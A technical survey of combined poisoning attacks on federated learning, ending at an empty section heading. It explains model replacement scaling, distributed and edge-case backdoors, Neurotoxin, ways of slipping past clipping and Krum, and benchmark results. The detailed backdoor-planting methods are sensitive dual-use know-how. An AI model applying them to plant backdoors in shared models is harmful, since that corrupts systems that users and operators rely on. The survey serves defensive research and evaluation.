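# Combined Attacks on Federated Learning: Poisoned Data, Altered Updates and Network Interference

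## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks (the *clients*) each train a copy of the model on their own records. They send back only an *update*, the change to the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine what it computes. A central server merges the updates into a shared *global model*. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google has since used it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, WeBank to predict credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies to search for drugs.

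Federated learning is designed so that the server never sees the clients' raw data, but this is also a weakness because the server cannot check how a client produced its update. An attacker can corrupt a client's training data, alter the update itself, enrol fake clients, or interfere with the traffic between clients and server. A *combined attack* coordinates two or more of these methods.

### One round of training

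Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. The server selects clients from those that meet its conditions (a phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi). The selected clients download the current global model. Each client then trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, in which it takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The server collects the clients' updates and merges them. It then applies the merged update to the global model.

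The standard merging rule is *federated averaging*. Let $w_t$ be the parameters of the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ the set of selected clients, $m_k$ the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $u_k$ its update, meaning its trained parameters minus $w_t$. The server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} m_k u_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} m_k}$$

where $\eta$, the server's learning rate, sets how far the model moves. With $\eta = 1$ the new global model is the average of the clients' models, and clients with more data count for more.

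Averaging the parameters of neural networks generally does not work, but it can when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images each and averaged them. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same ones. Every selected client must therefore receive the same current global model, including any client that an attacker controls.

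### A few constant participants, or a small sample of very many

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In *cross-silo* learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations. They are almost always available, the server can identify each one, and each may take part in every round. In *cross-device* learning, the clients are a million to ten billion phones or other devices. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round over 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of those sampled drop out before they report, and any one device will probably take part only once.

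A single hostile client has much more influence in a small consortium than among millions of phones. A compromised hospital in a consortium of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, and the attacker can adapt the attack as training goes on, whereas a compromised phone may never be selected for training. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the number of hostile clients also varies from round to round when clients are sampled at random. If an attacker controls 10,000 of ten million phones, a round of 1,000 phones contains one hostile phone on average, but about 37% of rounds contain none. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, attacks were much less effective once the attacker controlled less than 1% of the clients.

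### Where an attacker can step in

The earliest point of attack is the local data. *Data poisoning* corrupts the examples or labels a client trains on, and it requires only some influence over what the device records. The simplest version flips labels. For instance, in a system that reads the digits 0 to 9, the attacker may replace each label $l$ with $9 - l$, so that images of a 2 are labeled 7.

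An attacker who controls the client's software can also tamper with local training by changing the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the definition of error. The attacker can instead skip training and write the update by hand, or multiply an update so that it outweighs the others. All of these are called *model poisoning*. Poisoned data also produce a poisoned update, so every data poisoning attack has an equivalent in model poisoning. Cao and colleagues concentrate on model poisoning for that reason, and because earlier studies had found it more effective against federated learning, though they also test a label-flipping attack. It is less clear whether poisoned data could reproduce every altered update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but add that far more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning, which could therefore still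 do more damage in total.

*Network-level attacks* target the connection between client and server. They observe, block, delay or alter messages, and they need no control over any client. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists outsiders who intercept traffic as a separate kind of adversary, alongside hostile participants and a hostile server. Avent and colleagues mention interception but set it aside because, they argue, direct control of the client gives the attacker strictly more power. Their argument holds for the content of one client's update, but not for an attacker who blocks updates from honest clients. Blocking raises the share of hostile updates among those that reach the server, and the attacker doesn't need to control any of the blocked clients.

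The last opening is the list of participants. A *compromised client* is a genuine participant, with real data, that the attacker has taken over. A *fake client* is one that the attacker has created, usually without real data. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) report in *Fake or Compromised?* that researchers typically assume the attacker holds under 1% of all clients when they study compromised clients, and more than 10% when they study fake ones. An attacker can easily create fake clients by running many emulated phones on one machine, but a service with good protection against false accounts can keep them out. A hostile server would be a fifth opening, but Cao and colleagues assume the server is not hostile, as do most researchers who study poisoning.

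### What attackers want and what they know

An *untargeted attack* is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A *targeted attack* is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs or classes without affecting the rest. A *backdoor* is a targeted attack that makes the model assign the attacker's label to any input containing a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of an image. The usual measure for targeted attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted test inputs that the model labels as the attacker wants.

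Papers use these terms loosely. Avent and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both call every targeted attack a backdoor, even when the attacker adds no mark to the input. Both give the example of a model that labels green cars as birds but labels other cars correctly. The categories also overlap, since a targeted attack on a feature that appears in every test image is in effect untargeted. But the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters for detection. Ordinary testing reveals a general loss of accuracy, whereas a server operator who does not know which inputs the attacker has chosen is unlikely to test them.

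An attacker's knowledge limits what they can do. An attacker who controls clients knows at least those clients' data and updates, and the training settings. They usually have the global model too, because the server sends it to clients, but if a phone takes part only once, its copy soon goes out of date.

Other clients' updates are harder to obtain, and many of the stealthier attacks depend on them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 15 attacks and 17 defences, sorts attacks by whether they need these updates. A Little Is Enough, an attack that needs honest updates, takes their mean and standard deviation for each parameter and sets the hostile value just far enough from the mean to do harm without standing out. An attacker who cannot eavesdrop has to estimate those statistics from the clients they already control.

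Knowing the merging rule also helps the attacker. Cao and colleagues describe a method, developed by Fang and others, in which the attacker computes the updates that push the merged result as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take. The method is strongest when the attacker knows every client's data and update. Assuming this is sensible for testing a defence, but few real attackers would know so much.

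### The basic merging rules

Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients send an update of 1 and a hostile one sends −20. The mean is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the hostile client has reversed the direction of training. It could produce any other mean the same way, for example −5 by sending −59. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if the server takes any fixed weighted sum of the updates, a single *Byzantine* client (one that may send anything) can make the result equal any vector it likes, provided it knows the other updates.

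*Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of abnormal updates. The simplest such rule is the *coordinate-wise median*, which treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value. With $n$ updates, and $u_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th parameter of update $i$, the merged value is

$$g_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,j}, \dots, u_{n,j}).$$

In the example the median is 1, whatever the hostile client sends. The *trimmed mean* drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the set $R_j$ of clients whose values remain:

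$$g_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i \in R_j} u_{i,j}.$$

With $k = 1$ this also gives 1. The server has to set $k$ to at least the number of hostile clients, which it does not know.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how good such rules can be. If each of $n$ clients holds $m$ examples from the same source and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is hostile, then for a class of well-behaved problems no method can push the error below the order of

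$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and so does the median when each client has enough data. Adding clients shrinks the second term but does not change $\alpha$. Even under the best rule, the attacker keeps some influence, in proportion to their share of the clients.

*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates. It picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most $f$ hostile clients, each update receives the score

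$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$, and the update with the lowest score becomes the merged update. The restriction to near neighbours is there to stop collusion. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, one hostile client sends −20, and a second sends −1.33, the average of the other nine. A rule that adds up the squared distances to *all* other updates gives the second hostile client 392 and each honest client 446, so the hostile update wins. Krum with $f = 2$ counts only the six nearest neighbours. Honest updates then score 0 and the hostile one about 33.

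*Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) defines *Multi-Krum* as the average of the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case $m = 1$. Other papers describe a stepwise version that runs Krum, sets aside the update it selects and runs Krum again on the rest, so results reported for Multi-Krum may not be strictly comparable. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$ and some further conditions, and the rule can fail badly when these are not met. Cao and colleagues report that an attack designed against Krum raised the error of a digit classifier from 10% to 90%.

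*Clipping* makes no comparison between clients. It shrinks any update longer than a limit $\tau$ down to that limit:

$$\tilde{u}_i = \frac{u_i}{\max(1, \lVert u_i \rVert / \tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 2$, the attacker's −20 becomes −2 and the mean becomes 0.7. The attacker still affects the mean, but no more than an honest client could. Sun and colleagues tested this with one attacker in every round of 30 clients, and assumed that the attacker knew the limit and kept within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss of performance on the main task, while a limit of 5 was too high to suppress it by itself.

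*FLTrust*, from Cao and colleagues, gives the server a reference point of its own. The operator collects a small clean dataset, of about 100 examples, and in each round the server trains on it to obtain its own update $u_0$. Each client's update receives a trust score, the cosine of the angle between it and $u_0$, or zero if that cosine is negative:

$$T_i = \max\left(0, \frac{u_i \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_0 \rVert}\right).$$

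The server then rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and averages the results using the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\,u_i.$$

If the server's own update in the example is 1, FLTrust gives the hostile update of −20 a weight of zero because it points the opposite way. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely on an honest majority, but FLTrust does not. In one digit-recognition test with 60% of clients hostile, it kept the error at 4%, the same as plain averaging with no attack. However, someone must gather clean data that resemble what the clients hold.

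### Why honest updates can look hostile

The worked example makes these rules look better than they are, because all nine honest clients agree, which real clients rarely do. One person may type in Spanish and another in medical abbreviations, and one hospital may treat children while another treats veterans. Researchers call such data *non-IID* (not "independent and identically distributed"), meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues note that with IID data, the error a client measures on its own examples equals, on average, the error over everyone's examples, but with non-IID data it can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of that error.

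The nine honest clients now send −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and their mean is still 1. A hostile client joins and sends −2, which one honest client also sent.

| Merging rule | Nine honest updates of 1, one hostile −20 | Nine scattered honest updates, no attack | The same nine, one hostile −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean ($k = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
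| Krum ($f = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean after clipping ($\tau = 2$) | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The plain mean does best in the last column. The robust rules easily block the extreme value, but the modest one shifts them more than it shifts the mean, and nothing about it would justify discarding it. Clipping distorts the result even without an attack. The numbers are invented and a real model has millions of parameters, but in general, the more honest updates differ from one another, the harder it is to tell a hostile update apart from them.

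The theory behind the rules has the same gap. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true update. For ten clients with one hostile, their proof also requires the true update to be about 4.8 times as long as an honest update's typical deviation from it. In the scattered example, the true update is 1 and the typical deviation is about 1.8, so the condition fails by a wide margin. The convergence proof for FLTrust covers any number of hostile clients, but it also assumes that all clients' data and the server's own sample come from the same distribution.

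Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and concluded that non-IID data both strengthen poisoning and weaken robust aggregation. The mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues include in their comparison, may be the clearest illustration. The attacker's clients copy one honest client's update. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content, yet together they give that client's data far too much weight. Strict filtering can also exclude an honest client with rare data, because its updates are outliers too, and the model then loses information that only that client could provide.

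### Four meanings of "hybrid"

Much of the literature on combined attacks uses the word *hybrid*, but with several different meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it for attacks that alter both the data and the update of the same client. Typically, the attacker adds trigger images to the local training set, then alters the training or the resulting update so that the backdoor survives merging with other clients' updates. Most attacks in this group are targeted.

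Different clients can also use different attacks, with some flipping labels while others send noise or reversed updates. *FedGuard* (2025) describes a defence tested against such a mix, with seven kinds of attack in every round, up to 90% of clients hostile and strongly non-IID data.

Mozaffari and colleagues use "hybrid" to describe the mix of clients an attacker controls. Their adversary compromises a few real clients, trains a generator of synthetic examples on the data found there, and gives the generated examples to a large number of fake clients. All of these clients may then send the same kind of poisoned update.

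A fourth meaning comes from *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020), which studies a variant in which each client keeps its own model and the system learns how the clients' tasks relate. A direct attack injects poisoned data into the target clients. An indirect attack injects it into other clients, and the damage spreads to the targets through the learned relationships. The paper's hybrid attack injects poisoned data into both the targets and other clients at once.

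*Combined attack* is the better general term because it also covers pairings that none of these definitions include, such as blocking traffic while poisoning updates. The attacks must be coordinated, so two unconnected attackers who happen to poison the same round do not count. Direct plus indirect injection is a borderline case, since both are data poisoning and differ only in route. The four meanings also require different comparisons. Adding an altered update to poisoned data leaves the number of hostile clients unchanged, so any extra harm comes from the combination. If an attacker instead adds 100 fake clients to five compromised ones, the number of hostile clients rises from 5 to 105, and the fair comparison is with 105 hostile clients of a single kind.

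## Poisoned data and an altered update from the same client

A model trained on poisoned data learns what the attacker put there, but the server then averages that client's update with many honest ones, and most of the effect disappears. To preserve the effect in the global model, the attacker can also alter the update, enlarging it so that it survives averaging, shaping it so that it passes inspection, or both.

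Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, showed that altering the update can succeed when poisoned data alone does not. Ten clients trained a classifier of clothing images, and one hostile client tried to make the model label a particular sandal as a sneaker. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image to that client's data had no effect on the global model. When the client instead trained directly for the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten, the global model was highly confident in the wrong label after three rounds.

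### Model replacement

The best-known attack of this kind is described in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). The attacker tries to replace the global model with a backdoored one, $X$, and a single hostile client can do this in one round.

The client starts from the current global model $w_t$, as an honest client would. In the image experiments, each training batch of 64 contained 20 backdoor images with the attacker's label. The rest were ordinary images with correct labels, which preserve accuracy on the main task. The client then minimises

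$$\alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{anomaly}}.$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification error on the mixed batch, so it covers both the main task and the backdoor. The anomaly loss $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, for instance by its distance from $w_t$. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores detection, while a smaller $\alpha$ makes the model less conspicuous but reduces backdoor accuracy somewhat. The attacker has to know or guess what the detector measures. A learning rate below that of honest clients also helps keep $X$ close to $w_t$.

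The last step is to scale the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the merging rule as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \in S_t} u_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of *all* clients, including those the server did not select. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update $u_a$ gives

$$u_a = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{i \neq a} u_i \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t).$$

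The attacker can drop the sum because honest updates largely cancel out once the model is close to convergence. This leaves the ordinary poisoned update multiplied by $n/\eta$.

With 100 clients and $\eta = 1$, the scaling factor is 100. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the backdoored one. If the client sends the unscaled update of 0.03, the server adds 0.03/100 = 0.0003 and the parameter becomes 0.5003. If the client sends the scaled update of 3, the server adds 3/100 = 0.03 and the parameter becomes 0.53. Honest updates that add up to 0.05 for that parameter would shift the result by only another 0.0005.

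The factor depends on how the server averages. The form of federated averaging given earlier divides by the amount of data held by the selected clients only, so ten selected clients with equal data and $\eta = 1$ would give a factor of 10. An attacker who knows neither $n$ nor $\eta$ can raise the factor each round and measure the backdoor's accuracy. Factors below $n/\eta$ do not fully replace the model but can still produce high backdoor accuracy.

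### How well replacement worked

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with 100 clients and ten selected per round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a particular feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. One scaled update immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other images. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually. Training on poisoned data without scaling the update did not introduce the backdoor in one round.

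The gap remained when the attacker could attack repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. On a second task, next-word prediction for posts by some 80,000 Reddit users, eight compromised clients were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning alone would need on this task, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results section.

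These results warrant some caution. The accuracy of each image backdoor was measured on rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures. Only the attacker held images with the backdoor feature, so no honest client trained the model to label them correctly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack still works when honest clients hold similar images, but that the model forgets the backdoor faster. Backdoors planted early in training also tend to disappear quickly, while honest updates are still large.

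Scaling has also been less effective in other work. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), which studied how differences between clients' data affect backdoors, multiplied the malicious clients' weights by 5 and by 10. Attack success rose only slightly, and the model's accuracy fell.

### What clipping does to a scaled update

*Coward* (2025), a paper on backdoor detection, describes model replacement as easy to detect because a scaled update is conspicuously long. The server does not have to identify the attacker, because clipping removes most of the benefit of scaling.

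Take the same 100 clients and suppose the whole difference $X - w_t$ has length 0.6. The scaled update then has length 60. A clipping limit of 2 shrinks it thirtyfold, so the parameter's entry falls from 3 to 0.1 and the server adds 0.001. The parameter moves to 0.501, a thirtieth of the way to its target. In general, one clipped update covers at most the fraction

$$\frac{\eta\,\tau}{n\,\lVert X - w_t \rVert}$$

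of the distance, where $\tau$ is the limit. Scaling any further changes nothing.

The formula also shows that the attacker can still repeat the attack over many rounds, although this works only if honest updates do not undo the progress in between. The attacker can also use several clients at once, since $z$ clients can send $z$ updates of length $\tau$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that five hostile clients in a round of 100 could keep their updates within the normal range and still reach 50% backdoor accuracy.

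The attacker can also look for a backdoored model closer to $w_t$. Sun and colleagues did this by restricting the update's length during training so that the scaled update would stay within the clipping limit. With 30 clients per round, the scaling factor was 30, so clipping limits of 3, 5 and 10 allowed unscaled updates of length up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. An update of length 0.1 was too short to insert the backdoor, so the limit of 3 suppressed it.

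The length of the update needed to plant a backdoor depends on the poisoned data. In the word-prediction task, teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3 at a scaling factor of 80. Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rare word "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Unusual triggers and common target words allow shorter updates, so an attacker facing a clipping limit would choose poisoned examples that help keep the update within it.

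The two groups draw different conclusions about clipping. Sun and colleagues found that a tight limit had almost no effect on the model's performance in digit recognition. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested word prediction with 1,000 clients per round, a clipping limit of 15 and added noise. Some backdoors survived when 5% of the round's clients were hostile, and clipping and noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at predicting words. But five of their ten backdoor sentences needed weights beyond the limit, so even this loose setting excluded half of them. Clipping clearly weakens one-round replacement, but whether it can stop the attack without harming the model seems to depend on the task and on how many hostile clients divide the attack between them.

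The defence is harder to apply under *secure aggregation*, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. The server cannot measure any single client's update, so each client would have to prove that its update is within the limit. Sun and colleagues note that such proofs exist but that making them efficient was still a research problem when they wrote.

### Boosting only the hostile part

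Bhagoji and colleagues, who worked on the same problem at about the same time, objected to scaling the whole update. They say this damages the global model because it also multiplies whatever the client learned from its ordinary data, and they found replacement ineffective before the model had converged. They instead scaled only the part of the update that serves the attacker.

Their attacker has to satisfy two checks that a careful server might run. One tests whether the client's model is much less accurate than the others on validation data, and the other whether its update lies unusually far from theirs. A first version of the attack puts everything into one objective:

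$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \rho\,\lVert u_a - \bar{u}_{t-1} \rVert.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the attacker's chosen labels, $\lambda$ is the boost, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the client's ordinary data, and $\bar{u}_{t-1}$ is the average honest update of the previous round. The attacker can work out this average from successive global models. With ten clients and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the hostile model passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

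*Alternating minimisation* pursues the two aims in separate steps. In each pass, the client takes a step towards the wrong label, boosts it tenfold, and then takes ten steps that reduce the ordinary training error and the distance from honest updates. These ten steps undo most of the disruption from the boosted step. With this method, the distances between the hostile update and honest ones overlapped throughout training with those among honest updates, and the hostile model was about as accurate as the global one.

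The method also worked against robust aggregation. Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. A boost of 2 was enough because Krum does not average updates. The coordinate-wise median failed even against the simpler attack without a boost, with confidence in the wrong label close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

These results are striking, but the test was narrow. The attacker mostly aimed to have a single image misclassified, all clients drew their data from the same distribution, and in the ten-client runs the hostile client took part in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the last condition is essential. They say a backdoor planted by boosting fades quickly, so the attacker has to keep renewing it, whereas replacement works after the attacker takes part in one round.

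### Splitting the trigger between clients

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) changed the poisoned data and kept the scaling. Its distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger, such as a pattern of coloured bars, into four pieces. Each of four hostile clients adds a different piece to its training images, relabels them and scales its update. The attacker later activates the backdoor with the complete pattern, which no client trained on. Each client's data and update look less unusual than they would if it had used the whole trigger.

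The complete trigger nevertheless worked better than any of its pieces. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it still had a success rate of 89% fifty rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for a conventional attack in which one client used the whole pattern.

Xie and colleagues matched the two attacks by the number of altered pixels, but not by the number of scaled updates. The four distributed attackers submitted scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single conventional attacker submitted one, in round 18. Some of the distributed attack's extra persistence may therefore come from repetition. A second experiment is fairer on this point, because hostile clients took part in every round under both attacks. The distributed attack still had the higher success rate on all four datasets.

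*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by giving each hostile client a different combination of trigger pieces, leaving out only the empty combination and the full trigger. A trigger cut into $m$ pieces yields $2^m - 2$ such combinations, so four pieces require 14 hostile clients. The attack also used model replacement. After 120 rounds, its success rate on MNIST was 99.5%, compared with 64.6% for DBA, and on a set of traffic signs it was 57.8%, compared with 1%. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 79.5% compared with 70.7%. The comparison again equalised the number of altered pixels, although a four-piece DBA needs only four hostile clients.

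### Rare inputs and a limit on length

Honest clients erase a backdoor when their own data contradict it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, therefore poisoned inputs that honest clients rarely hold. These *edge-case* examples were photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks in the CIFAR-10 test, and sevens from old Swedish church records labelled as ones in the digit test. The attack needs no trigger, because the model misclassifies a rare kind of input. The attacker still has to mix in ordinary data, because training on edge cases alone made the attack weak.

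The paper is especially useful because it tests the same poisoned data with and without an altered update. In the data-only version, the client trains normally on the mixed data. In the second version it uses *projected gradient descent*. Whenever training carries the model $w$ further than a distance $\delta$ from the global model, the client pulls it back to the boundary:

$$w \leftarrow w_t + \delta\,\frac{w - w_t}{\lVert w - w_t \rVert}.$$

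If $\delta$ is no larger than the server's clipping limit, clipping does not change the update. A third version adds model replacement but still keeps the scaled update within $\delta$.

Wang and colleagues let one attacker take part every ten rounds and tested five defences: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median and adding a small amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, the data-only attack got past clipping and the geometric median but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, because training on the poisoned data produced an unusually long update. With carefully tuned limits, attacks that also altered the update got past all five defences. Krum even helped them, since it may discard the honest updates and use only the hostile one. On a tweet sentiment task, the data-only attack also got past Multi-Krum, so the benefit of altering the update varied with the task as well as the defence.

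The attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled edge cases, although it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. The Krum defence never selected an honest client that had correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, so it excluded the data that would have corrected the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect that such backdoors exist. Many models have adversarial examples, inputs that a small change causes them to misclassify. If a change of size $\varepsilon$ is enough for every edge case, then under certain conditions some altered set of parameters produces the same errors on the unchanged inputs and leaves the other training examples alone. For one layer with weights $W$, the required alteration satisfies

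$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho},$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge cases and $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are. The bound grows with the number of targets, so a backdoor with few targets may fit within a tight clipping limit. It does not guarantee that an attacker can find those parameters, or that they survive averaging.

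### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that backdoors in a word-prediction model lasted well when the trigger was rare. Most of the model's parameters represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data, so honest clients seldom overwrote the parameters that held the backdoor.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, turned this into a general method. Honest updates concentrate most of their length in a small share of the parameters. The attacker ranks parameters by how much they have been changing in the global model, keeps the $k$ that change least, and sets the rest of the hostile update to zero:

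$$u'_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ least-changed parameters} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The change takes one line of code in an existing attack. The paper reports that, across ten language and image tasks, this change could double how long backdoors lasted after the attacker stopped. The added durability matters most to an attacker who cannot count on being selected again.

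### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The attacks above date from 2018 to 2024, and later papers treat most of them as baselines. Much recent work optimises the trigger instead of relying on scaling. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) alternates between searching for the trigger that best separates the backdoor from the main task and training the local model on that trigger. The best trigger changes as the global model changes, so the attacker keeps recomputing it. Attackers can add this method to existing attacks.

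*DOPA* (2025) is designed for an attacker with one client that is rarely selected. That client simulates training on several kinds of data and looks for a trigger that works along all the simulated paths. The attack needs no access to other clients' data, and it exploits the differences between clients that would otherwise weaken a backdoor. *SPA* (2025) also aims for stealth and persistence, but criticises earlier trigger-optimising attacks for still tying the trigger to the target label through an ordinary classification loss. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) replaces the usual corner patch in an image with triggers that carry meaning in the scene.

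Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) return to poisoned data alone in *PoiCGAN*. They argue that altering updates is more complex, takes more resources, requires more control over the client and is easier to detect. They train an image generator on mismatched images and labels so that it produces pictures of one class under the label of another. They report attack success 83.97% higher on average than the baselines, with main-task accuracy falling by less than 8.87%. This result challenges the assumption that a more elaborate attack is more dangerous, but the target is industrial image classification, and the result does not show that data poisoning is more effective in general.

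### A benchmark in which plain data poisoning came first

The FLPoison benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025, supports that challenge. It tests each of 15 attacks against each of 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training methods and with both IID and non-IID data, which makes 2,040 settings. The training methods are FedSGD, in which clients send an update after a single local pass, and FedOpt, in which they train for several passes first. With the benchmark's server learning rate of 1, FedOpt amounts to federated averaging with equal weights.

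BadNets, the simplest backdoor in the comparison, had the highest average success rate on both datasets. In this attack, clients stamp a fixed trigger on some training images, change their labels and otherwise train normally.

| Attack | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (data only) | 74.2% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 94.2% |
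| DBA | 63.3% | 69.3% | 39.6% | 93.3% |
| Model replacement | 57.3% | 63.4% | 58.4% | 69.9% |
| Edge-case | 40.5% | 66.2% | 59.7% | 84.5% |
| Neurotoxin | 25.5% | 69.0% | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Label flipping (data only) | 9.1% | 70.1% | 26.6% | 91.5% |
| Alternating minimisation | 5.1% | 58.2% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| No attack | – | 71.2% | – | 95.1% |

Model replacement also reduced main-task accuracy on MNIST by 25 points, which an operator would notice in ordinary testing. Label flipping, the other attack that uses only poisoned data, did badly, so the result favours one simple backdoor more than data poisoning in general.

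Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the attacks' sensitivity to their settings. BadNets has little to tune, while the combined attacks depend on scaling factors, loss weights and the number of training passes. Values that suit one dataset or training method may weaken the backdoor or wreck training in another. This explanation is plausible and is consistent with how the results vary. On MNIST, Neurotoxin's success ranged from 15.2% with FedSGD and IID data to 74.6% with FedOpt and IID data, where BadNets reached 63.0%. With FedSGD and IID data, edge-case attacks reached 70.7% and BadNets 50.1%. On CIFAR-10, however, BadNets led in all four combinations of training method and data.

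Averaging attack success over defences can also hide the benefit of a combined attack. Suppose one attack always succeeds against three defences and never against a fourth, while another succeeds 60% of the time against each of the four. The first has the better average, 75% to 60%, but it is useless against an operator who runs the fourth defence. In FLPoison, average attack success on CIFAR-10 ranged from under 10% to over 60% depending on the defence. Altering an update to pass inspection should help mainly against the strict defences, which count no more in the average than the defences BadNets already beats.

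The attacks also have different goals. Edge-case attacks target rare inputs, while BadNets targets any image with the trigger. Bhagoji and colleagues designed alternating minimisation to misclassify chosen, unmodified images, but the benchmark describes it as an attack on inputs that carry a trigger, so its 5.1% may be weak evidence of how well it performs the original task.

The number of hostile clients is probably just as important. All clients in FLPoison take part in every round, and in the FedOpt runs four of the 20 are hostile. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that data poisoning on CIFAR-10 with that share of hostile clients, 20%, could match model replacement with 1%. In their test of a BadNets-style trigger, the success rate of data poisoning never rose above the 10% expected by chance, while model replacement succeeded. FLPoison shows that an attacker with a fifth of the clients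 and constant access may gain nothing from altering updates. It provides much less evidence about an attacker with one client in a hundred that the server rarely selects, the situation model replacement was designed for.

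## Different attacks from different clients in the same round

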